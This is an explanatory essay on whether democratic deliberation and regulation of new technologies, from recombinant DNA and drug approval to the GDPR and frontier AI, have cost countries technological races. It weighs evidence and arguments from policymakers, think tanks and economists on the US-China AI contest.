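# Has democratic deliberation over new technologies cost nations technological races?

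## What deliberation, delay and losing a race mean here

Democratic governments have often slowed or restricted a new technology while they worked out what to do about it, as they did with genetic engineering, stem cells, medicines, nuclear power and personal data. They usually did so despite warnings that less hesitant countries would pull ahead. Artificial intelligence has made it pressing to know whether those countries did. Some people believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, could dominate the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace how that belief feeds a contest between the United States and China, and quote President Donald Trump's version of it: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On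 this view, a few months of hearings about safety could be ruinous. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the conclusion that nations must therefore abandon safety oversight. Because the AI contest is still going on, much of the evidence about how far deliberation sets a country back has to come from older technologies.

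### Deliberation, delay and five kinds of rule

Democratic deliberation here means public decision-making about a technology through legislatures, hearings, courts, citizen boards, or agencies answerable to them. Some definitions are narrower. In *New Directions* (2010), the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues described a collaborative process with "respectful debate of opposing views and active participation by citizens", and a lawsuit over a power station would probably not qualify. The broader meaning fits this question better because the worry about rivals concerns how long public institutions take, whether or not the people in them are respectful.

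Deliberative delay is the time lost in developing or using a technology because people are waiting for a decision or obeying a rule. Deliberation does not always cause such delay. In May 2010 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had built a bacterial genome from chemicals and made it work inside a cell of another species. President Barack Obama asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to review the field of synthetic biology. The Commission held three public meetings and reported in December. It wanted risk assessments before anyone released synthetic organisms outdoors, but its covering letter said it saw no reason for new federal regulations or a moratorium (a temporary halt to a defined kind of work). Laboratories could continue working throughout the roughly seven months of deliberation.

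Delay can also happen without any rule. English investors did not invest in mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and the history of technological restraint, gives this example in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

People who argue about races tend to run together five rather different restrictions:

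- A voluntary pause by scientists, such as the one on certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Researchers agree among themselves to stop, and no law punishes a laboratory that carries on.
- A limit on public funding, as with American stem cell research. The work stays legal, and anyone with private money can do it.
- A licence for each facility, as with nuclear power stations. The owner needs a fresh decision for every site. If the decision comes late, after the owner has borrowed heavily to build, each month of waiting also adds interest.
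- Premarket approval, under which a company may not sell a product until an authority has judged it safe or effective. Medicines are the standard case. Research goes on in the meantime; sales do not.
- A general rule on conduct, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Companies mostly don't have to wait for permission, but they bear the cost of compliance for as long as the rule lasts.

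Real regimes mix these kinds, as German law on genetic engineering did. The distinctions still matter, because evidence about one kind is a poor guide to another. If a funding limit did no harm, that is weak evidence that a licensing system would do none, since scientists can get round a funding limit with money from a foundation.

The five also differed in how democratic they were. Scientists who pause voluntarily answer mainly to one another, and citizens may hear of the decision only afterwards. The GDPR went through the European Parliament and the governments of the member states. Drug regulation falls in between, because unelected officials decide on each medicine under a statute that elected legislators wrote. A short, harmless voluntary pause would therefore be favourable evidence about pauses, but only indirect evidence about democracy.

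### What a country can win or lose

A technological race is a contest in which countries gain from being ahead of rivals in developing or using a technology. A country's lead is how far ahead it is in time, output, market share or capability. There is often no finish line, though the word "race" suggests one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the space race had an obvious end, with a flag on the Moon, but that AI has no such endpoint. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) likewise describes a competition with "no clear prize or finish line".

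A country in a technological race might have at least four aims: to invent the technology first, to hold the largest share of the industry, to put the technology to wide use, or to gain a military advantage. Countries often achieve one without another. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were all more sophisticated scientific powers than the United States, which was not the uncontested leader in machine tools. Yet American manufacturers used those tools to spread production with interchangeable parts, and the country became the world's leading economy, as Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal* recounts. Japan, by contrast, innovated well in the late twentieth century but did not capitalise on its innovations and never overtook the United States, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose argument Foundation for American Innovation's *From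 Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises.

The same split appears in AI. Polyakova's *Who Is Winning the AI Race?* puts the United States ahead on capability and capital, and China ahead on cost and industrial capacity. No European company has a model near the top of the rankings, yet she calls Ukraine the world's fastest adopter of battlefield AI. Its drones now steer themselves through Russian jamming, and by her figures this has raised their strike rate from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says a three-month gap between the best models can vanish if the army that is behind puts its models to work faster. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts at least five races between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations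 and to bring it into the economy.

This makes "deliberation lost us the race" a vague claim unless the person making it says what the race was for. A premarket approval rule might keep a product from a country's own citizens for years while its companies keep inventing and sell their products abroad. A limit on research funding might keep a country from making discoveries, though its industry could later license them from someone else.

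Once the prize is fixed, a country that delays can end up in one of five positions.

- Lasting competitive loss is a fall in relative position that persists after the government lifts the rule or the matter settles. Some rules, like drug approval, never go away, and there the test is whether the gap persists once companies have adapted.
- Relocation means that research, production or investment moves to another jurisdiction because of the rule. Threats to leave don't count.
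- A brief setback is a loss of ground that the country later makes up.
- No measurable effect means that the data show no difference. Perhaps there was none, or perhaps the data are too coarse to reveal it.
- A gain leaves the country better placed than it would otherwise have been, for instance because clear rules reassured investors or customers.

Relocation overlaps with the others. A company may build a factory abroad but keep its laboratories and profits at home, so the country loses jobs but keeps most of its lead. If the laboratories follow the factory, relocation leads to lasting loss. Whether a loss is brief or lasting also depends on what the winner gains. Where rivals can catch up, a year's delay sets a country back by only a year. If the first country to arrive really could lock everyone else out, as some expect of AGI, any delay long enough to change who arrives first would cause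 a permanent loss.

All five outcomes concern a country's position relative to others, not harm to its own people. Suppose a regulator takes two years longer than its foreign counterparts to approve a good medicine, a gap economists call a drug lag. This can be bad policy even if the country's drug companies remain the strongest in the world, because patients who needed the medicine suffer and some may die. If two rivals adopt the same slow procedure, neither gains on the other, but patients in both countries wait. A slow regulator may also keep a dangerous medicine off the market, so its rules can be good policy even if they lose the country a race.

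### How to tell whether a rule caused a loss

Saying that a rule set a country back means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from a similar case that the rule didn't cover.

A government restricts one field of research. Its scientists published 100 papers in the year before the rule and publish 120 a year some time later. Taken alone, this looks like healthy growth, and a minister could honestly report that the field had expanded under the new rule. But a similar field, with no such rule, also started at 100 and has reached 160. If the restricted field would otherwise have grown in the same way, it too would have reached 160. It is 40 papers short, or 25% below expectation:

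(120 − 100) − (160 − 100) = −40, and 40 ÷ 160 = 25%

This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences and traces it back to the 1840s. Because the method compares changes, the two groups don't have to start at the same level. The estimate depends on the "if" in the example, that without the rule the two fields would have changed by the same amount on average. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption.

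This comparison can mislead if there is a confounder, another cause that changed at the same time and could explain the result. Perhaps the unrestricted field acquired a cheap new instrument that year, in which case the instrument explains some of the 40 missing papers. Perhaps the restricted field had already run out of easy problems. Researchers can have more confidence in the comparison if the two fields moved together in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without the restriction.

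The estimate can also be wrong if scientists acted before the rule took effect. If they heard it was coming and hurried their papers into print, the starting figure of 100 is too high and the estimate exaggerates the damage. The estimate understates the damage if they quietly shelved projects in advance, because the starting figure is then too low. Baker and colleagues point out that when an announcement changes behaviour, the analysis has to start from the announcement.

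Spillover from one group to the other can also inflate the estimate. Suppose both fields would have reached 140 papers without the rule, and enough scientists switched fields to move 20 papers across. The figures are again 120 and 160, but the restricted field has lost only 20 papers, half the estimate, and the country has lost none, because it publishes 280 either way. Comparisons between countries have the same problem whenever companies relocate to the benchmark country, because each move lowers the home figure and raises the foreign one. The resulting gap between the two rivals is real, but it is larger than the loss the rule caused at home.

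The estimated shortfall also depends on whether growth is compared in absolute numbers or in percentages. Suppose the comparison field had been larger and had grown from 200 papers to 320. If we expect the restricted field to add the same 120 papers, it should reach 220, and the shortfall is 45%. If we expect it to grow by the same 60%, it should reach 160, and the shortfall is 25%. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, argue that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one scale to the other. They conclude that difference-in-differences does not deserve the label "quasi-experimental", which Baker and colleagues give it, or any more automatic trust than other ways of analysing observational data. That may be too harsh on careful studies of hundreds of counties, but it seems about right for comparisons between nations. Nations differ greatly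 in size, and there may be only one on each side, so one odd event in either could produce the whole difference.

Even a sound estimate covers only what somebody counted. A field can publish fewer papers and still produce the discovery that matters.

### The cases nobody remembers

Historians are also more likely to hear of some cases than others. Maas argues that technologies that were proposed but never built tend to become obscure, while frightening new weapons and failed arms control stay vivid, so people underestimate how often societies have held back. When he described his list of delayed, restrained or abandoned technologies online, it had about 160 candidates, and he said that many still needed much more analysis. The research group AI Impacts has also collected cases in which people resisted a tempting technology. Its *Resisted technological temptations project* lists brainstorming,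 asking around and searching written work among its methods. These are sensible ways to find examples, but they don't yield a random sample, so nobody can use the examples to compute how often deliberation leads to loss.

Motives are also hard to recover. Maas warns that later observers see an abandoned technology and assume it could never have worked. Observers can also make the opposite mistake and see restraint where the technology could not compete. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to culture, saying that buyers came to see petrol engines as more masculine and wanted to go touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries stored too little energy to compete, in which case there was little restraint to explain.

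The missing cases bias the evidence in both directions. If a rule kept a company from ever forming, there is no bankruptcy to record and no founder to complain, so the harm goes unseen. Deliberation that ended quickly and stopped nobody, like the synthetic biology review of 2010, is also easy to overlook because it leaves little to argue about later. Recombinant DNA, nuclear power and the GDPR are famous partly because people fought over them. A few famous cases can still refute the claim that deliberation always makes nations lose races, since that takes only one counterexample, and they can show how a loss happens when there is one.

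## The view that deliberation loses technological races

People who worry that deliberation loses technological races are mostly concerned with the contest with China over AI, and they object to particular rules more than to public debate. Hardly anyone argues that deliberation loses every race. On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down, as the head of the American AI company Anthropic had urged the day before. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and that he said winning would help to address the risks.

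In 2026, two members of Congress announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Later that month, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, responded that China would not stop developing advanced AI if the United States did. It argued that a ban would therefore give China a decisive lead without removing the underlying risks. Its president, Daniel Castro, wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

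The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion because it generally distrusts regulators. It expects advanced AI to keep improving whatever Western governments do, so American rules would mostly put the United States at a disadvantage against China. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Cato's Londoño (2026) still sees room for light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns. Fear of China can also lead to support for a larger government role. In *US "National Power Industries" Are in Deep Jeopardy* (2025), ITIF calls markets "indifferent to national power" and wants Washington to shape industry deliberately.

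The argument briefly affected policy in 2026, when Trump postponed an executive order on AI, saying that it could hinder competition with China. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar one, which asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, according to an article on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

### Cruz's lesson from the internet

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes a historical case for the same view. In *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the committee's transcript of a hearing that May, he says that Washington chose a light touch for the internet in the 1990s. Congress deregulated through the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and put a moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, while European countries adopted heavy-handed rules. He says the American and European economies were virtually identical in size in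 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributes virtually all of that difference to technology and the boom in shale oil and gas. In later remarks, published in the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he calls Europe's method "prior approval" and says it killed the European tech industry.

Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports in *Winning the AI Future* (2025) that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. He also reports that the United States has 75% of the value of the world's unicorns, private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, while Europe has 3%. These figures are more relevant to the argument than total output is, because they measure the industry that the rules governed.

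Cruz's comparison resembles a difference-in-differences study with one region in each group. It works only if Europe and the United States would have grown at the same rate under the same rules. A difference of about 1.3 percentage points in annual growth turns parity into a 50% gap over 32 years, and many things could cause a difference that size. The American population grew faster than Europe's, which raises total output even if nobody becomes richer. A stronger dollar also makes the American economy look larger when economists measure both in dollars. According to Cato's own essay, another cause is the talented immigrants who lead so many American technology companies.

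Cruz attributes the gap between the American and European economies to shale and technology, and only technology is related to internet rules. Suppose Europe's economy is 100 and the American one is 150, with shale accounting for 10 of the extra 50 points and technology for 40. If rules explain half of the difference in technology, they explain 20 points, but Cruz's figures are equally compatible with 40 points or almost none. European rules also could have caused the gap only if they came before European companies fell behind. A weak industry may itself make regulation more likely, since fewer domestic companies can lobby against it.

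Another difficulty with using the internet as a warning against deliberation is that Congress deliberated in public over the Telecommunications Act and chose to regulate lightly. If Cruz is right about the economics, his example shows that the content of the rules mattered, but it is little evidence about the effect of the time Congress spent choosing them. It better supports the case against making innovators wait for permission, which is narrower and more plausible.

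### The argument in five premises

Put together, these cases amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Deliberation delays the work.
2. A rival does not delay.
3. The delay hands the rival the lead.
4. A country that has lost the lead finds it hard to regain.
5. Losing does more harm than deliberation prevents.

The argument depends on all five claims being true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Someone who holds the view could fairly answer that a one-in-three chance of permanent defeat is high enough to worry about.

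To confirm that deliberation delays technological work, one would have to find projects that stopped or started late because of a rule while similar projects elsewhere went ahead. A project that kept its pace while officials argued would count against the claim. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* offers two possible examples of such delays, both from the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on compliance, the equivalent of 355 full-time engineers for a year, and Microsoft launched its AI assistant late in Europe. Meta's compliance work was substantial, but the company employed roughly 70,000 people at the time, so it took up about half of one percent of the workforce. Microsoft's delay made European customers wait, but it may not have slowed the research.

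The claim that a rival would continue during a pause is partly a prediction. Pigman (2026), in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, reports that even Anthropic, while suggesting a global pause, warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The best evidence for the claim would be a Chinese industry that kept its pace, or sped up, during an American halt. The claim could be refuted if China adopted comparable limits and its laboratories followed them. It could also be refuted if China slowed down unintentionally, because its companies had been learning from American models and now had less to learn from. ITIF thinks this second possibility is becoming less likely, since Chinese firms no longer simply copy Western innovations.

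A country loses its lead through delay only if the delay is longer than the lead. A country that is six months ahead and pauses for three months is still three months ahead, provided its rival has not sped up. The premise that delay loses the lead therefore gets weaker as the lead grows, so people who say America is far ahead have less reason to say it cannot spare a moment. In January 2026, Trump claimed that the United States led China in AI "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) cites experts who put the lead at a few months, which would make the premise much stronger than it is on Trump's estimate.

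### Why a lost lead might stay lost

The argument depends largely on the claim that a leader, once overtaken, cannot simply catch up again. ITIF's *Assessing the Clout of US National Power Industries vs. China* (2026) distinguishes industries by how easily a country could rebuild them. Furniture making could restart fairly quickly, but semiconductors and aerospace could not, because production is complex, firms need deep knowledge of the product, and both industries depend on a network of suppliers and skills that ITIF calls the "industrial commons".

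Part of this is learning by doing, in which a producer's costs fall as it gains experience. Suppose unit cost falls 20% each time a company's total output doubles. A company that has built 8,000 units is three doublings ahead of one that has built 1,000, so its unit cost is about half as high (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). It can undercut the newcomer, win the next order and gain still more experience. This advantage can shrink over time. If each company builds another 8,000 units, the totals are 16,000 and 9,000, and the leader's unit cost is 83% of the follower's. But someone has to buy the follower's more expensive units in the meantime, which may require sustained government support.

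The advantage lasts longer when skilled people gather in one place. Engineers want to live where many companies might hire them, and companies want to open where many engineers live. If a rule drives enough of both abroad, lifting it may not bring them back, because each group will wait for the other to return first. Researchers can test this by checking whether people and laboratories return after a restriction ends.

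A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone does. Thierer (2025), in testimony to the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, says that AI systems have network effects and strong economies of scale. But a RAND study cited by ITIF found that Chinese language models' share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. That is alarming for American companies, but it is also evidence against lock-in, because customers who switch that quickly can presumably switch back.

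Standards may hold customers more firmly. The US government's *AI Action Plan* page asserts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. A country that has built its data centres and software around one supplier's equipment must pay for the system a second time to replace it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned at the 2025 hearing of "another Huawei", referring to the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. She meant that the United States could fall behind and then have to ask for the removal of systems already in place. One could test whether standards trap customers by counting how many changed supplier after a better product appeared and measuring what the change cost them.

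The mechanism most specific to AI is self-reinforcing capability, meaning that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. An Anthropic report of June 2026 warned that within two years AI systems might design, train and improve their own successors, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Whether such a process would make an early lead grow depends on how one measures the lead. Suppose both countries' systems improve along the same curve, with one country six months behind. The follower reaches every level six months after the leader, however steep the curve becomes, but a steeper curve widens the gap in capability at any given time. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the follower's, and if it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable (2⁶). Self-reinforcement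 alone doesn't stop the follower from catching up to each level, but the lead becomes permanent if the leader can use its advantage to block the follower or to attract the money and chips the follower needs.

The longer history gives mixed evidence on whether technological leads last. In *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War*, Atkinson (2026) notes that the United States has been the dominant techno-economic power for about 125 years, since it overtook Britain and Germany. Such a long lead is evidence that leads persist, but Britain lost its own, and ITIF, for which Atkinson writes, predicts that China will soon pass the United States in many advanced industries. Atkinson blames complacency in both cases. If he is right, the mechanisms protect a leader for decades but not indefinitely, and a country can lose its place without pausing to deliberate.

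### What losing would cost

Suppose all of that holds. Deliberation would still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm:

reduction in the chance of disaster × harm of disaster > increase in the chance of losing × harm of losing

If a delay cuts the chance of an AI disaster by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing to China by four points, it is worthwhile only if the disaster would be more than four times as bad as losing. Castro's point about China also affects this comparison, because an American pause removes little of the danger if a rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

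Cato calls the cost of strangling AI "incalculable" and regards the dangers as speculative. ITIF takes a similar view of the most dire risks. But losing the race is speculative too, so Cruz's fear that Chinese AI will spread surveillance and state control deserves the same scrutiny as the fear that machines will escape control. Comparing these dangers would require evidence about serious accidents and near misses, and about what countries have done with technological dominance.

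Some of the claimed losses also have little to do with which nation wins the race. In comments to Congress, ITIF (2026) estimated that raising annual productivity growth by one percentage point would make the American economy 22% larger by 2045. If a rule delayed all of that extra growth by a year, the economy would be about 21% larger instead. Londoño (2026) warns of another such loss in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, arguing that a pause would let criminals catch up with the people who defend computer systems.

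### Rules that outlast their reasons

Another argument is that even a few months of hearings could lead to years of obstruction, because legislators write rules early, when they know least about the technology, and the rules stay in place. *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), also by Londoño, points out that thirty years ago no lawmaker foresaw how many small businesses the internet would support. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, Cruz proposes letting companies apply for two-year waivers from existing rules of this sort.

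Established companies may then defend the rule, because they can afford the lawyers and the same cost may put new competitors out of business. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. In September 2026, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive of seeking regulatory capture. Trump argued that strong rules would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports both objections, which conflict because a rule that bankrupts the leaders does not protect them.

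The effect on newcomers also depends on how legislators draft the rule. Cato says that rules based on model size or computing power inherently favour large companies. That seems backwards for a rule that applies only above a high threshold, because a start-up with a small, efficient model would escape it. The objection would look much stronger if large companies gained market share after a rule took effect, but not in similar markets without the rule.

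Like restrictions, exemptions can persist. The internet tax moratorium that Cruz admires began as a temporary measure for a young industry, and Congress made it permanent in 2016, after the industry had matured.

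## The views that deliberation costs little or can help

The argument that deliberation loses races depends on all five of its premises, so a critic has to refute only one. Critics have challenged different premises, and their objections don't depend on one another. Some think that rules do little harm because scientists and companies adapt. Others think that something else caused the declines people blame on rules, that clear rules help an industry, or that reaching a technology first matters less than using it widely.

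### Scientists and companies adapt

Few rules stop all work in a field. Scientists who can't run one experiment can usually run another, and a company that faces a new rule can hire lawyers and carry on. Deliberation may therefore delay some work, but not enough for a rival to take the lead.

Much of the relevant research concerns environmental rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed studies of how such rules affect trade, jobs, productivity and the location of factories. They found harm in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but it was small compared with general trends in production.

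When a company in France reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that size. To check whether the rules were responsible, they looked at surges in foreign demand, which French exporters don't control. Exporters generally innovated more when demand grew in the markets they already served. Those just below 50 employees responded much less, presumably because growth would have pushed them past the threshold.

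Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the data. They estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. That lowers annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%, which would leave the economy roughly 3% smaller after thirty years. This supports the view that the costs are small, but not that they are brief, because they last as long as the law does. The economy-wide figures depend on the model, since nobody can observe a France without the threshold.

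The study also found that the rules reduced only incremental patents, not more radical ones. If a company is going to grow past the threshold where the rules take effect, it has a reason to aim for an advance big enough to make that worthwhile. If safety rules worked the same way, they might do little to slow a country in a race for breakthroughs. But safety rules might apply to the breakthroughs themselves, which French labour law does not.

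China's AI industry has also had to adapt to rules. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before releasing a generative AI service to the public. Abiri reports that Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for its assessment, but that most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. More than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026). China's experience shows that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry, although Chinese AI might have advanced even faster without the rules. A six-month wait would also be a serious matter for a country that leads by only a few months.

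The biggest problem with this reply is that the people who adapt best are also the easiest to see. A famous laboratory can find private money or lend a researcher to a colleague abroad, while an obscure one may drop the project. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would sink a start-up. A French company that stays at 49 employees and never starts a new product line doesn't close or move abroad, so nobody counts it as harmed. Studies of leading scientists and companies could therefore find almost no harm even if the rule did a lot of harm elsewhere.

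### Something else caused the decline

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024) makes the leading case against the common view that regulation is the main reason for Europe's weakness in digital technology. She accepts that European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73%. But she attributes this gap mainly to Europe's fragmented market, underdeveloped capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent. If she is right, Europe's experience is poor evidence that delay hands a rival the lead.

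Bradford's best evidence is about timing. She says that Europe did not regulate the digital economy heavily before 2010, while Cruz says that it chose heavy-handed internet rules in the 1990s. A European directive of 2000 protected platforms from any general duty to monitor users' posts, much as American law did. Google began in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and Europe produced no comparable company in those years. Bradford also notes that Europe's later rules fell mainly on large American companies, which kept innovating.

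The timing is less clear than this suggests, because Europe had a data protection directive from 1995. Bradford considers it weaker than the GDPR, but she also cites the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who believes that strict privacy rules held back European start-ups while American law helped companies in Silicon Valley. The health of the American giants is also poor evidence of how small European companies fared, since they had less money to spend on compliance. A rule that came too late to start a decline could still have prolonged it.

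Finding other causes also doesn't show that the rule had no effect. Bradford concedes that it is hard to measure how much each of her four causes matters relative to the others, and the same is true of regulation. The causes may also make one another worse. A company that struggles to raise capital will find the same compliance bill harder to pay, so it makes little sense to divide the blame for its failure between the two. The fragmented market, one of the obstacles she lists, is partly a problem of regulation, because companies face different laws in different countries. A single European rule might therefore be better for business than the national rules it replaces, even if it is stricter than American law.

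### Clear rules can help

Deliberation may speed up work on a technology over time if it settles disputes that would otherwise slow the work down. Investors may hesitate to fund a product that the government could ban next year. Customers may refuse to use it if they think it is dangerous, and neighbours may try to block the building that houses it. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. Such opposition could slow AI more than a safety law would. Those who think deliberation helps can point to Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

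The best-known general version is the Porter hypothesis. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better ways of working, and that the gains can exceed the cost of compliance. The OECD distinguishes a weak version, in which rules stimulate innovation, from a strong version, in which they also raise productivity. A rule would pay for itself only under the strong version, since a company might invent a cleaner process that is more expensive to run.

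Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The estimates varied widely, some positive and some negative, and the most likely result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole states, regions or countries than in studies of single firms or industries. This makes some sense, because a rule that hurts many existing companies can still benefit the country if new ones take their place.

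Abiri cites the same article for the much stronger claim that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. The article covered 103 publications and found no such consistency. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did publish a meta-analysis of 58 papers, *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, but they studied green innovation in particular and set out to explain why earlier results were mixed. Dechezleprêtre and Sato agree that environmental rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology, but conclude that the benefits do not appear large enough to outweigh the costs of the rules. On this evidence, the weak version of the hypothesis looks plausible, while the strong version seems to hold occasionally.

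Abiri has better evidence from finance. Britain's financial regulator runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test new products under its supervision. Companies that took part saw their funding rise by 15% and were 50% more likely to raise capital. The sandbox also cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Some of the funding gain may reflect which companies the regulator chose to admit. More importantly, the time saving is relative to the regulator's usual procedure, so it shows that review can be made faster but not that it is faster than having no review.

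The same is true of American medicines. The median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, when Congress let the regulator charge companies fees. This suggests that much of the delay from safety rules comes from understaffing and vague procedures, which a government can fix. Direct evidence on AI is scarcer. Abiri presents one survey of institutional investors as early evidence on AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets.

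This reply is weakest for the period before a rule exists, because a long debate can itself create the uncertainty that keeps investors away. Clear rules can also be very restrictive. A permanent ban is clear, but it leads investors to put their money elsewhere.

### Wide use matters more than arriving first

Jeffrey Ding challenges the idea of a race to a breakthrough. He distinguishes a country's ability to produce new inventions (innovation capacity) from its ability to spread them through the economy (diffusion capacity). He thinks diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses in many industries and depend on further inventions in those industries. Electricity, the standard example, raised productivity only after people had reorganised factories and invented appliances such as washing machines. He argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that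 America's rise through machine tools did not depend on dominating the most important inventions in electricity and chemicals.

On this view, even if deliberation lets a rival reach a breakthrough first, the rival may not have gained the lead that matters. In US Senate testimony titled *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) sorted the indicators in a 2020 index of national innovation into measures of innovation and diffusion. China's average world ranking was 13.8 on innovation, close to the American average of 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Ding said that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

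Abiri disputes a different premise, that a country which loses its lead will struggle to regain it. In a popular ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The MMLU scores probably exaggerate how far China caught up, because two models that both score close to the maximum can't be far apart. Still, the United States didn't keep a wide lead despite having about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

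But a short lead is also easier to lose, so Abiri's evidence gives a country less reason to fear permanent defeat and more reason to fear being overtaken. Which fear matters more depends on what a country could do with a lead of a few months.

Some of Ding's evidence is also out of date. In 2023 he and two co-authors wrote that China trailed in language models by "years, not months", whereas Graylin and Rosenwasser now place several Chinese models at or near the frontier. They also report that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. OpenRouter is one service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, so its traffic is an imperfect measure of worldwide use. Still, the trend fits the claim in Osaji (2026), *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, that Beijing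 wants dominance through cheap, open-weight models that other countries will adopt.

So the importance of diffusion need not reassure Americans. But China's use of AI at home may be less impressive than its exports. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics treats domestic and international diffusion as separate races and thinks China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume.

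Ding's argument also changes which rules seem likely to hold a country back. A short pause in training the most advanced models might do little harm, but a rule that stops hospitals and small businesses from using existing ones could do a great deal. Ding describes harm of this kind in China, where he says internet censorship and requirements to store data locally have made it harder for small businesses to use foreign cloud services, and strict controls on political content may slow the spread of generative AI. His work therefore gives stronger grounds for worrying less about breakthroughs than for worrying less about regulation.

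Ding's argument is weakest if AI capability compounds. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and train engineers. If advanced AI can do much of that work, the country with the best systems may also be able to spread them fastest, and the distinction between innovation and diffusion will matter less. Ding also told the Senate that his analysis concerns economic growth and has less bearing on military power, where reaching a capability first may matter more.

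### The questions that divide the two sides

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and older technologies can help to answer the first four.

- Does a pause change who leads? One has to compare the gap between countries before and after the pause, and find out whether the rivals paused as well. The recombinant DNA pause is a natural place to look.
- If work moves abroad because of a rule, does it return once the rule is relaxed? Genetic engineering in Germany and stem cell research in the United States both raised this fear. Lasting departures would count heavily against the view that people adapt.
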